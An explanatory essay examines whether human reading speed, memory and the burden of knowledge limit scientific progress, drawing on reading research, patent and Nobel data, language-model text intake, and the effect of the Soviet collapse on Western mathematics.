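# Whether scientific progress is limited by human cognitive capacity

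## The argument, and how much one person can read

Scientific progress depends on people learning what others have found and adding to it. One explanation of its pace is that the human brain limits it, because no one can read, remember and combine more than a small fraction of what others have written. Psychologists are interested in the question because they measure how fast people read and how much they retain, and economists because research seems to yield less per researcher than it used to. Computer scientists have joined them since the arrival of language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text, which can process documents faster than any person can.

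The idea that science might reach a limit is much older than these programs. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange remarked that there is only one system of the world to find, and in 1996 the science writer John Horgan published *The End of Science*, a book on the limits of knowledge. Lagrange worried that the world might hold only so many great discoveries, while the cognitive argument concerns the limits of the people looking for them.

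Ahmed Alkhateeb, a cancer biologist, made that argument in a 2017 *Aeon* essay, "Science has outgrown the human mind and its limited capacities", and proposed handing part of the scientific process to machines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) that once a machine with general intelligence can read at a basic level, it will know far more than any human ever has. Noah Smith goes furthest in *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), arguing that AI can already absorb the entire literature, reach the edge of research very quickly and tell human scientists where it is, though he allows that some essential task may still need people.

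Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Discovery needs existing knowledge. A researcher must know what others have found before adding to it.
2. A human mind takes in that knowledge at a bounded rate.
3. The stock of knowledge grows faster than any mind can take it in.
4. Human minds therefore set the pace of discovery.
5. A machine that read everything would lift the bound, and science would speed up.

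Premise 4 does not follow from the earlier premises without two further assumptions. The first is that a discovery requires a single mind to hold a good part of the literature. The second is that no other step, such as running the experiments, is slower than reading. Most of the disagreement is about these two assumptions. The numbers behind premises 2 and 3 are easier to check.

### The speed of reading

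Marc Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants in his 2019 review, *How many words do we read per minute?* He estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Textbooks had long given 300 as the typical figure. People who read English as a second language, including many scientists, are slower. Speed-reading courses promise much higher speeds, but Brysbaert agrees with an earlier review by Keith Rayner and colleagues, which found that nobody can exceed 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

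Psychologists are less sure what sets this limit. One rough calculation is based on the eye, which makes four fixations a second and sees seven letters clearly at each. At six characters a word, counting the space, that gives 280 words a minute. If the eye were the only limit, a better way of displaying text might raise the rate. Ronald Carver, a reading researcher, presented 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute, some in print and some as speech. He found that the amount people understood per minute peaked at about 300 words a minute for both. Other researchers put the peak for listening lower, but Brysbaert also concludes that people read at about the maximum speed at which they can listen. This suggests that reading speed is limited by how fast people can understand language, whether they see it or hear it.

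Estimates from neuroscience support this. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the human retina sends the brain roughly ten million bits a second, while speech carries about 39 bits a second in each of 17 languages, because speakers of faster languages convey less information per syllable. The same survey cites the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who put the total output of human behavior near 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this last figure measures how much uncertainty about an outcome a person can remove each second. For a typist, it depends on how many characters she types each second and how unpredictable they are. Two critics, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They may well be right, but the limit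 would still apply to reading a paper, which is deliberate thought.

### One reader against the literature and the web

Take a reader who does nothing else, for eight hours a day, every day of the year, for 60 years:

- 238 words × 60 minutes × 8 hours = 114,240 words a day
- 114,240 × 365 = 41.7 million words a year
- 41.7 million × 60 = 2.5 billion words in a lifetime

Lifetime reading comes to 1.8 billion words at the slow end of Brysbaert's normal range of reading speeds and 3.2 billion at the fast end. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that a person reads 7,280 books in a lifetime, close to the 7,426 in Thomas Jefferson's collections. Its most extreme case is the British prime minister William Gladstone, who claimed 22,000. If we assume 100,000 words per book, the typical lifetime total is 0.7 billion words and Gladstone's is 2.2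 billion, so 2.5 billion is a generous ceiling for real readers.

The US National Science Board counted 3.5 million science and engineering articles worldwide in 2024, according to the Association of American Universities, which cites the board's latest indicators. Article lengths vary a good deal, but if we assume an average of 5,000 words, the year's output is 17.5 billion words. The full-time reader would need 420 years, or seven lifetimes, to get through it. If the average were 3,000 words, it would still take four lifetimes. Even at the impossible speed of 1,000 words a minute, a lifetime of reading would not cover one year's articles.

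The best available estimate of how much text is on the web comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised with figures for 2024). They count in tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. A token is usually taken to be three quarters of an English word, though their own samples gave 0.8. They estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and assume four bytes to a token. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median, which allows for the uncertainty in each input, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. For the whole web, including pages that search engines do not reach, they estimate 3,100 trillion. The largest training sets for language models held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor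 of about 2.4 a year, so newer sets may be considerably larger.

| Body of text | Words | Reading lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering articles of 2024 | 17.5 billion | 7 |
| A large training set of 2024 | 8 trillion | 3,200 |
| The indexed web | 408 trillion | 163,000 |
| The whole web | 2,480 trillion | 990,000 |

No plausible correction to the inputs would let one person absorb the internet, since even the low end of the interval for the indexed web comes to more than 40,000 lifetimes of reading. But the web is a poor measure of what a scientist needs to read. Villalobos and colleagues judged that, after duplicates are removed, only 10% to 40% of web text is worth using even to train a language model, and an immunologist would presumably keep much less. Language models had not absorbed the internet either, since a training set of 10 trillion tokens is about 2% of the indexed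 web.

Only the row for scientific articles bears on the argument, and it poses a problem for premise 4. If one reader would need 420 years to read one year's articles, 420 full-time readers could finish them in one year. Science employs far more people than that, so people can easily read everything that scientists publish if they divide it up. But no one person can take it all in, and a reader who finds something useful must pass it on by talking or writing, at the rates above.

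Premise 3 also needs a closer look. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Barreiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of articles in the two main indexes rose by about 47% between 2016 and 2022, or 6.6% a year, while the number of practicing scientists grew little if at all. A conference poster by Hanson gives the counts as 1.9 million and 2.8 million. For an earlier period, *The Memory of Science* (2016) puts the growth of publications at 4% a year and attributes it largely to growth in the number of researchers, which was 4% to 6% a year from 1997 to 2012. In both cases, each scientist can read a smaller share of the literature. Twice as many scientists may write twice as many papers, but each still reads at 238 words a minute, so the share each can cover halves. At 4% a year, annual output grows nearly fivefold over a 40-year career.

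More papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. Hanson and colleagues suggest that part of the recent growth may come from efforts to open publishing to more researchers, which they welcome, and to publish negative results. Others would point to career incentives and to researchers splitting one study into several papers. Growth in the number of articles is therefore an upper bound on growth in the stock of things worth knowing, which nobody has a good way to measure.

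### How much of it stays

Reading is useful only to the extent that people remember what they read. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Thomas Landauer (1986) used several methods to estimate how much information an adult retains from experience. His estimates were around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle 1988) describes the main method. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took sensitive tests, such as true-or-false questions, minutes to days later. He compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to remove the effect of lucky guesses, and divided what remained by the time spent studying. The result was about two bits a second, whatever the material.

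At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, a full-time reader who reads eight hours a day for sixty years, or 631 million seconds, would retain 1.26 billion bits, about 158 megabytes. The 2.5 billion words she read take up some 12.5 gigabytes as plain text, so she keeps roughly 1% of it by volume. Several percent may be closer, because written English is repetitive and compresses well. Merkle warns that Landauer's figure is good only to an order of magnitude and leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Even if she retained ten times as much, which would raise the percentage considerably, the gap between one person and the literature would hardly change.

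### Nobody needs to read everything

The obvious reply is that science has progressed even though scientists have never tried to absorb the whole literature. They specialize, search, and skip papers that are irrelevant or redundant. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) describes how researchers filter papers by reading the abstract or scanning the text quickly, and suggests that scientists in every generation have probably felt unable to keep up with the literature.

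This reply is strong, and its limits can be estimated. In *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted over ten thousand papers on human-AI interaction for 2025, an average of 30.2 a day. At 5,000 words each, a specialist would have to read for more than ten and a half hours every day to keep up. Reading 30 abstracts of 200 words takes only about 25 minutes, so a specialist can follow a field of this size through its abstracts and read properly the few papers that look important. This doesn't work across all of science, where a year's abstracts would take 17 years of full-time reading and the titles alone, at a dozen words each, would take a full year.

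Search engines do much of this work, but a search returns what matches the query, so a researcher has to suspect a connection before she can look for it. *The Memory of Science* raises the possibility that the large number of recent papers makes scientists less able to explore distant parts of the literature. Specializing has drawbacks too, since a specialist must rely on collaborators for the knowledge she gives up, and even a narrow field takes years to learn. Each generation must learn more before it can contribute, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge.

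The reply succeeds against the crude version of the argument, that progress is slow because people cannot read the whole internet. Progress could still be slow for a narrower reason, which is that one person seldom knows both of the things that need to be combined.

### Reading, combination and comprehension

People who say the human mind limits science may mean any of three limits, and a remedy for one may not affect the others.

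All the calculations so far concern the reading limit, which is how much text one person can take in and remember. More time would relax this limit, and so would more people if they can divide the work.

The combination limit is how many known facts or ideas people can combine and try out. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of papers. Ten thousand papers, about one year of human-AI interaction research, make 50 million pairs, and the 3.5 million articles of 2024 make about 6 trillion. A person who considered one pair every second, on the schedule of the full-time reader, would need almost 10,000 lifetimes to consider them all. Nearly all of those pairs are worthless, and a good scientist never considers them, so the practical question is how well people guess which ones to try. Working memory limits how well they can guess. The psychologist George Miller put its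 capacity at seven items, plus or minus two. Experts get around this by chunking, which means treating a familiar pattern as one item, but they can only chunk what they already know, which is usually their own field.

The comprehension limit is the bound on what a human mind could understand given unlimited time. Philosophers disagree on whether such a limit exists. If it does, no amount of help with reading would get people past it.

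Smith's claim about assimilating the literature concerns the reading limit. His larger prediction of a golden age of discovery also requires machines to relax the combination limit by picking out the pairs worth trying.

### How a language model takes in text

Premise 5 imagines a machine that reads everything. Existing language models take in text in three ways, and each of them loses something.

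The first is training, in which a program feeds the model a stretch of text and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. The procedure stores no copy of the text as such. Ten trillion tokens occupy about 40 terabytes, whereas a model with, say, 500 billion parameters occupies one terabyte at two bytes per parameter. The model best retains what many documents repeat. It may well lose a dosage that appears only once, in one paper, and may then produce a plausible but wrong one. In this respect, a trained model resembles Landauer's subjects more than a library, although it was trained on thousands of times more text than they have read. Developers also discard much of the web before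 training starts.

A model can also work from the exact wording of text in its context window, which holds what a user or another program supplies, along with the model's own output so far. By 2025 several developers offered windows of a million tokens, or 800,000 words. That is the length of 160 papers of 5,000 words each, which is far more than a person can keep in mind at once but a tiny part of one year's literature. Models have tended to miss details in a very long window that they would catch in a short one.

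Retrieval combines the two. A search program finds documents that seem relevant to a question and places them in the window, so the model need not rely on what it retained from training. The weak point is then the search, because a paper it misses contributes nothing to the answer. The Atlas project shows where material is lost in practice. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues considered only open-access papers, and a language model screened the candidates and kept 40,148. They could get the full text of only 32,470, about four in five, because some links were dead and others led to pages with no download. A language model then extracted 308,802 claims from 31,741 of those papers, around ten per paper. Reading the same papers would take one person nearly four years full-time, so this is a real gain, but ten claims leave out much of any paper.

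Eliot Cowan, chief executive of the startup Autoscience, told Semafor in March 2026 that reading ten papers a week is very hard for a person, while AI systems can read 17,000 and pick out the relevant ones. Cowan has a product to sell, but the arithmetic supports his claim about volume. It is harder to establish whether the systems pick the right papers.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* raises a deeper objection to premise 5. It argues that current systems excel at prediction within an existing framework but are not set up to replace the framework. For example, James Clerk Maxwell reduced many separate laws about electricity and magnetism to four equations, which turned out to imply radio waves that nobody had detected. The essay argues that a system trained on the measurements of the day might have predicted them perfectly and never found radio. Nobody has run that experiment,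 so this is a conjecture, and a risky one given how quickly the systems change. But it does identify a step that the premises leave out, which is that someone or something still has to form a new concept from the material that reading supplies.

### Other explanations of slow progress

If science now yields less for each unit of effort than it once did, a cognitive limit would explain the decline, but so would at least three other things.

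Fishing out, a modern version of Lagrange's worry, is the idea that researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so the remaining ones are harder for everyone, even a scientist or machine that has read everything.

A second explanation is institutional. *How AI could slow scientific progress*, an Effective Altruism Forum post summarizing a longer essay, lists academic incentives that reward quantity over quality, reliance on flawed theories, and the scientific community's limited attention. Of these, only limited attention is even partly a cognitive limit. The post warns that AI could make the other two worse by producing still more papers.

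The third is the pace of experiments. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and more pilots don't help once the planes run out. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in each field, meaning how much one more unit of thinking helps when everything else stays fixed. Cells grow at their own speed, and clinical trials take years. Spending gives a crude sense of how small a part of research reading is. An article takes 21 minutes to read, while NCSES's *Discovery*, a US government statistical report, puts worldwide spending on research and development at $3.48 trillion in 2024, or about $1 million for every article published that year. The true cost of an article is lower, because much of that money pays for product development that never leads to one.

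A fall in output per researcher fits every one of these explanations, so it cannot decide between them. More specific evidence could.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading limit | Newcomers take longer to reach the most advanced knowledge in their field as its literature grows; tools that read for them bring discoveries without new data | Progress slows just as much where the whole literature fits in one head |
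| Combination limit | Sound conclusions lie scattered across published papers, and systematic search finds them | Systematic search turns up little that survives a test |
| Fishing out | Returns fall for people and machines alike until a new instrument or a new field opens | Returns recover in an old field when only the searchers change |
| Institutions | Equally able people with the same literature produce different amounts under different rules | Changing the rules makes no difference |
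| Pace of experiments | Untested hypotheses pile up, and subjects that need no laboratory speed up first | Laboratory sciences speed up as much as mathematics when reasoning becomes cheap |

If discovery speeds up once laboratories adopt language models, the models' ability to read more than a person can is only one possible explanation, because they also calculate, write code and run in thousands of copies at once. Smith counts the extra copies as a benefit separate from anything the systems have read. A cleaner test would keep the system's reasoning ability the same and change only how much of the literature it can access.

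## Inventors' ages, specialisms and teams, 1975 to 1999

If the reading limit slows science, newcomers should need longer and longer to reach the knowledge frontier, the most advanced knowledge in their field. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2008) looked for this effect in inventors' careers. Inventors can respond to this burden of knowledge by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower subject and relying on other people for the knowledge they lack.

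The inventors of the microprocessor had to rely on each other's expertise. Ted Hoff had the original idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he was probably the only person in the world who did.

### Patents as a record of careers

Jones used a database of the 2.9 million patents that the United States granted between 1963 and 1999. For the 2.1 million granted from 1975 onward, it also lists the inventors' names and the earlier patents each patent cites. He could follow a person from one patent to the next by matching names and middle initials. Patents don't give dates of birth, so he wrote a program that looked up names and zip codes on AnyBirthday.com, a website built on public records. The program found a unique match for 56,281 inventors.

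Patents don't show how much an inventor knows either, so he used proxies. He used age at first patent to estimate when an inventor's education ended. To measure specialization, he calculated how often consecutive patents by someone who patents alone fall into different classes, out of 414 technical classes. A specialist should switch less often. He left out teams because a narrow inventor can still move between fields with the help of colleagues. To estimate the depth of knowledge behind a patent, he counted the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on, and took the logarithm of the total.

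He drew six facts from these measures, three about change over time and three about differences in depth. In the table, a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average depth.

| Measure | Result | How general it is |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent, over time | Up 0.66 years a decade, 1985–1999 | Up in 29 of 36 technical categories |
| Inventors per patent, over time | Up from 1.73 to 2.33, 1975–1999 | Up in all 36 |
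| Solo inventors' switching between fields, over time | Down about 6% a decade, 1975–1993 | Down in 34 of 36 |
| Inventors per patent, by depth | Larger teams behind deeper patents | Holds for US and foreign patents |
| Solo inventors' switching between fields, by depth | 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points lower per standard deviation | Holds with and without controls for the field |
| Age at first patent, by depth | At most about 0.1 years higher per standard deviation | Average close to 29 in 31 of 36 categories |

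The growth in teams is large, at 35% in 24 years, but most of the other effects are small, and some are detectable only because the database is so big. Solo inventors switched fields between patents a little over half the time, and that share fell by about three percentage points a decade. The relation between depth and team size is weak for ordinary patents and strong for the deepest. By Jones's coefficients, moving from average depth to one standard deviation above it adds only 0.15 of an inventor, but the same step among the deepest patents adds one inventor. Jones also checked whether large teams cite more, which would make their patents look deeper than they are, and found that they cite slightly less.

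The similarity in age between fields surprised him. The average age at first patent was 29.5 in nuclear and X-ray technology and 29.1 in furniture and house fixtures, although one would expect a nuclear engineer to need more years of preparation than a furniture designer. Average team size varied far more, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs.

### Why depth would change breadth and leave training alone

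Jones built a mathematical model in which all six facts follow from people's choice of career. At the start of life, each person either takes ordinary work for a wage or becomes an innovator. An innovator also chooses an area, such as airplanes or drugs, and how much of it to learn. He pictures the knowledge beneath each area as a circle, of which an innovator learns an arc. Her breadth, b, is the share of the circle she covers, and D is the depth of knowledge in that area. Her education costs

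E = (b × D)^ε

where ε determines how steeply the cost rises with the amount she learns. Ideas then come to her at a rate of

A × X^χ × L^(−σ) × b^β

Here A stands for the opportunities in the area, X for the productivity of the whole economy and L for the number of people already working on the same specialty. The exponent σ measures crowding, since people with the same specialty partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how much breadth helps, for instance because someone who knows more has more to combine. χ is positive if existing technology makes new ideas easier to find, and negative if earlier inventors have already found the best ones.

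If inventing drugs pays better than inventing airplanes, new innovators will choose drugs, where crowding leaves each of them with fewer original ideas. They keep coming until innovators in both areas can expect the same lifetime income as a wage worker.

Each innovator also chooses when to stop learning, which is when a little more breadth would cost as much as it would bring in. With these formulas, education always costs the same proportion of lifetime income, β/(ε − β). Since incomes are equal across areas, people in every area spend the same amount on education.

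Breadth must then adjust to differences in depth, since it is the only thing left that can. If breadth times depth (b × D) must be the same in every area, innovators in an area twice as deep have half the breadth. Suppose each innovator in airplanes covers half the circle, so that two people can turn an idea into a product. In an area twice as deep, each innovator covers a quarter of the circle, and turning an idea into a product takes four people.

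As rising productivity raises incomes, each generation spends more on education. Depth also increases, in proportion to X^δ. People become narrower if depth grows fast enough relative to education, which happens when δ is greater than 1/ε. Jones's best argument for the burden of knowledge is his finding that inventors were starting later and also switching fields less. If the frontier had stayed where it was, longer training should have made them broader.

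The result for age depends on convenient formulas, because with other cost functions the proportion of income spent on education would vary between fields. It is also unclear how strongly the model's fit with the facts supports it, since a theory that predicted something surprising would deserve more confidence than one designed to explain it. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005) presented the six facts as predictions that he derived from the model and then tested. The later version starts with the facts and offers the model as an explanation.

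### What follows for growth

When the economy in Jones's model grows at a steady rate, that rate is

g = (1 − σ) × n / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

where n is the growth rate of the population. Productivity keeps growing at the same pace only because a growing population supplies more and more innovators, each of whom contributes less relative to what already exists.

The term β(δ − 1/ε) represents the burden of knowledge and χ represents fishing out, and the two have the same effect on growth. In an example with invented numbers, the population grows by 2% a year and σ is 0.25. With neither a burden nor fishing out, productivity grows by 1.5% a year. Setting χ to −0.5 lowers this to 1%, and so does leaving χ at zero and setting the burden term to 0.5. Jones accepts this, and says one can treat the burden of knowledge either as the mechanism behind what looks like fishing out or as something that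 slows growth further. Researchers can't tell the two apart using growth statistics, but they might be able to using evidence about careers, such as the six facts.

The damage to growth also depends on β, which measures how much narrow expertise restricts the ideas a person can combine. Teams in the model form and work together without expense or difficulty, but each idea still occurs to one person, so narrow expertise slows growth only because a narrow person has fewer ideas. If people get many of their ideas by talking to colleagues who know other things, β could be close to zero, and inventors could go on specializing with little loss. The paper's evidence shows that inventors became narrower, which fits the reading limit, but the paper does not estimate β.

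### Are inventors starting later?

The evidence on age is the weakest part of the case. Jones could look up ages only for inventors whose patents gave a zip code, and patents generally give one only when the inventor has not yet assigned the rights to an employer. About 98% of the patents with zip codes were unassigned, compared with 22% of all patents by US inventors. The 7.5% of US inventors he matched therefore include too many who had worked independently at least once. However, they had assigned most of their other patents to organizations, much as other inventors do, and controlling for ownership hardly changes the trend.

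The trend comes from only 6,541 of the inventors, who first appear in the records from 1985 onward, between the ages of 25 and 35. Jones needed these cutoffs because the inventors' names are recorded only from 1975, so a 50-year-old's apparent first patent in 1980 could really be her tenth. But many inventors start later. In a later and larger study, described in Brandeis University's *The age of invention*, 22% of first-time filers were over 50, though some of them may have held patents from before the records began. Jones found no upward trend in age windows that start at 35. Even in the 25-to-35 window, the rise over the whole period was less than a year.

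A narrow age window also makes fields look alike. To compare fields, he used first patents at ages 23 to 33, and an average over those ages can't be far from 29 whatever the field. If most people in a field began at 40, he would count only those who started by 33. He reports similar results for other windows, but those are narrow as well. The similarity between fields, which surprised him most, may therefore be largely a result of how he selected the data.

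In the larger study, *Invention and the Life Course*, Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2021) used directory websites to find the ages of 1.5 million US inventors with patents granted from 1976 to 2018. Among people with more than one patent, the age at first patent was lower in the most recent decade than in the one before, which is the opposite of Jones's trend. They suggest that the patent office may have relaxed its standards, or that larger teams make it easier for a young inventor to be named on a patent. The second explanation would do little to undermine Jones's theory, which predicts larger teams, but it would mean that age at first patent no longer shows when training ends. They also found many people whose first patent came in their 40s or later, so a first patent is a doubtful marker of when a career begins.

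Jung and Ejermo (2014), in *Demographic patterns and trends in patenting*, found similar results in population-wide data on inventors in Sweden. To their surprise, average age fell in all areas of technology while the level of education rose. Jones would expect inventors to be more educated, but not younger. Jung and Ejermo propose that inventors must keep renewing their knowledge, that new technological opportunities have opened up, or that people patent more readily than before. If knowledge goes out of date quickly, a recent graduate may have an advantage over someone with decades of experience.

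Data on Nobel laureates cover a longer period. Jones reports that for winners in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, the age at which they did their great work rose by 5.8 years per century between 1873 and 1998. Their age at highest degree rose by 4.1 years per century. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones estimates that innovators began producing major ideas eight years later at the end of the 20th century than at its start, and did not make up for the later start by producing more after early middle age.

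Some of the rise in the average age of great work could reflect an older profession. Clancy's *age and the impact of innovations* shows that between 1993 and 2019 the share of employed US PhD scientists and engineers aged 40 to 55 fell from about half to just under 40%, with most of the difference made up by people aged 55 to 75. But an older workforce would not explain why laureates took their highest degrees later. Laureates are few and unusual, but the evidence from them is harder to dismiss than 14 years of data on first patents.

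A later start may be only a small loss by itself. Starting 0.66 years later each decade removes less than 2% of a 40-year career per decade, while losing eight years over a century removes a fifth. The loss is greater if people do their best work young, and some evidence suggests they do. Kaltenberg and colleagues found that an inventor's solo patents from their early 20s receive about 50% more citations than the same person's patents at 41, although inventors patent most often in their early 40s.

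### Other reasons for longer training and larger teams

People may train for longer without having more to learn. Employers may ask for higher degrees when they have more graduates to choose from, and young scientists may stay in temporary posts because permanent ones are scarce. A crowded job market would therefore also produce the longer doctorates and more frequent postdoctoral positions in the life sciences that Jones cites as support for his theory.

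He would reply that credentials can't explain why inventors also became narrower. That is fair, but the two trends may have separate causes. Large companies divide up work for reasons of their own, cheaper travel and communication make teams easier to run, and firms may have become more generous about whom they list as an inventor. The fall in switching is also hard to interpret because it covers only people who patent alone, and the kind of people who do so may have changed as teamwork spread.

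The differences between deep and shallow patents support Jones's explanation, since changes in hiring or email would not obviously give deep patents larger teams than shallow ones from the same date. But deep patents may also come from complicated or expensive projects, which need more people however much each person knows. A better test would be a sudden increase in what researchers had to know, with no change in credentials. The collapse of the Soviet Union provided something close to that in parts of mathematics.

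### New ideas that replace old ones

Jones concedes that a scientific revolution could simplify a subject and reduce how much everyone who comes later must learn, although the argument so far assumes that knowledge only grows. Better teaching could also help, but he suspects that physiology limits how fast people can absorb knowledge.

Critics of the theory argue that simplification happens all the time. Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy, who put the earth at the center of the universe, spent centuries adding loops called epicycles to the planets' paths, and students had to master these before they could improve on them. Much of that learning became unnecessary after Copernicus put the sun at the center and Kepler replaced the epicycles that Copernicus had kept with ellipses. Chemistry likewise made much of alchemy unnecessary to learn. The critics also point out that people can use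 knowledge they don't have, as when a software entrepreneur buys a laptop without ever learning how to make a chip. If researchers are getting older and narrower, the critics would sooner blame cautious funders and academic hurdles.

The burden of knowledge does not have to grow, because new ideas can replace old ones. Jones's measure of depth doesn't allow for this, since it counts every patent in the chain of citations, including those that nobody needs to understand any more. But if replacement had outweighed accumulation between 1975 and 1999, new inventors should have started younger, moved between fields more and needed fewer partners. Jones found that teams grew in every technical category and that inventors switched fields less in almost every one. Age at first patent fell significantly in one category, computer peripherals, which had only 42 inventors.

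Tools don't explain the larger teams either. A company that buys a microscope does not list the microscope's maker as an inventor, so if most of the extra knowledge were built into tools, teams would have had little reason to grow. Academic institutions explain the growth of patent teams even less well, because corporations own about 80% of patents and teams grew in every category of owner. The critics have a better case on age, since we would expect younger inventors if new technologies keep opening fields with little to learn. Jung and Ejermo similarly suggest new technological opportunities as an explanation.

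### The cost of changing field

If each field takes years to learn, people who move to a new one should do worse there, and the loss should grow as fields deepen. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill, Yin, Jones and colleagues measured how far researchers' new work departs from their earlier work. For scientific papers, they compared the journals a paper cites with those its author had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. This "pivot penalty" appears across fields and career stages, among more and less productive researchers, and under different kinds of funding. Hill and colleagues conclude that adapting is very difficult and becoming more so.

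The penalty for changing field also appears in work on the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave even successful researchers a reason to move. At other times, people may change field when their own research is going badly, so their later work might have had less impact even if they had stayed. Collaboration does not remove the penalty, which counts against the idea that teams can make up for what each member doesn't know.

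Low impact can have causes other than a lack of knowledge, however. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the research's data and breadth but thought that the timing of rewards or changing preferences among journals might explain some of the result. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journal rather than by field, and wanted more on the benefits of pivoting. A newcomer's paper might be as good as anyone's and still get fewer citations because nobody in the field knows the author. Machines that read the literature for people could shorten the time newcomers spend learning, but would do little to improve their reputation.

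## Western mathematics after the Soviet Union fell

Jones's trends could have several causes, but the collapse of the Soviet Union allows a sharper test. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West and were ahead of it in some subfields. Within a few years of the collapse, Western mathematicians had much easier access to Soviet results, which added a great deal of knowledge to some parts of Western mathematics and little to others.

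The Soviet government controlled whether its scientists could travel, where they could publish and which foreign scientists they could write to. In 1936, *Pravda* accused Nikolai Luzin, a mathematician at Moscow State University, of saving his main results for foreign journals. Stalin spared his life, but from then on Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian and at home. According to Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialize in very different fields. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics.

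These differences depended a lot on where a few gifted people happened to work. Andrey Kolmogorov, for example, built a school of probability in Moscow that attracted some of the best young mathematicians for four decades. Soviet and Western experts expected the Soviet system to last, so mathematicians had no reason to consider its collapse when choosing their fields.

Persi Diaconis, a mathematician then at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for 20 years and that he had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Then he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, who told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

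The isolation was never complete. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) describes parallel developments that crossed the Iron Curtain more or less efficiently, and Western economists quickly adopted the work of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin. American organizations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but Western scientists did not always read them. In January 1962, NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, and the translated journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961.

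After 1990, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled, and the share going to Soviet papers from before the collapse rose 40% above its earlier trend. Some of those older papers had been available in English for years, so part of the barrier was finding out which ones mattered. The experiment requires only that the West learned more after 1990 in the subfields where the Soviets were strong, even if it already knew some Soviet mathematics.

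### Larger teams where the Soviets were strong

Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, used the Soviet collapse to test whether a burden of knowledge makes researchers collaborate. The working-paper version, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), uses Borjas and Doran's ranking of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics by the ratio of Soviet to American papers between 1984 and 1989. Integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations had the highest ratios, while geometry, manifolds, and commutative rings and algebras had the lowest.

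The main comparison is between these two groups of three, which they call Soviet-rich and Soviet-poor, and covers 133,497 papers published from 1970 to 2010. They left out every paper with a Soviet author, because Soviet mathematicians had become free to work with foreigners, which would have directly raised the number of co-authors.

| Average authors per paper | Before 1990 | After 1990 | Increase |
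|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-rich subfields | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet-poor subfields | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew in both groups, as they did in most of science. If cheaper communication and changing customs affected the two groups equally, the increase in the Soviet-poor subfields shows what would have happened without the new knowledge. Dividing 1.33 by 1.23 gives 1.08, an extra increase of 8%. The regression makes the same comparison while allowing for permanent differences between subfields and for changes common to all of them in a given year:

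log(authors) = β × (Soviet-rich × after 1990) + subfield effect + year effect

The estimate of β is 0.078, which again means an increase of about 8%. In absolute terms the increase is small, roughly one additional author for every seven papers.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether mathematicians became more specialized, by counting how many topics each had published on in the previous five years. The average was about two. After 1990 it fell by 7% more in the Soviet-rich subfields than in the Soviet-poor ones. The extra fall was 6% among mathematicians five years after their first paper, but only about 1% when the researchers followed the same individuals over time. Most of the narrowing therefore seems to have come from newcomers. This fits well with Jones's burden of knowledge model, in which people decide how much to learn at the start of their careers.

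The timing supports the theory less clearly. The gap in team size between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990 and then began to widen, which is good evidence that the collapse played a part. But the widening took about eight years to become statistically significant, and it was still going on in 2010. A slow start makes sense if the effect worked through new students. It is less obvious why a single release of knowledge would still be widening the gap 20 years later, when teachers could already have worked the most useful Soviet results into their courses.

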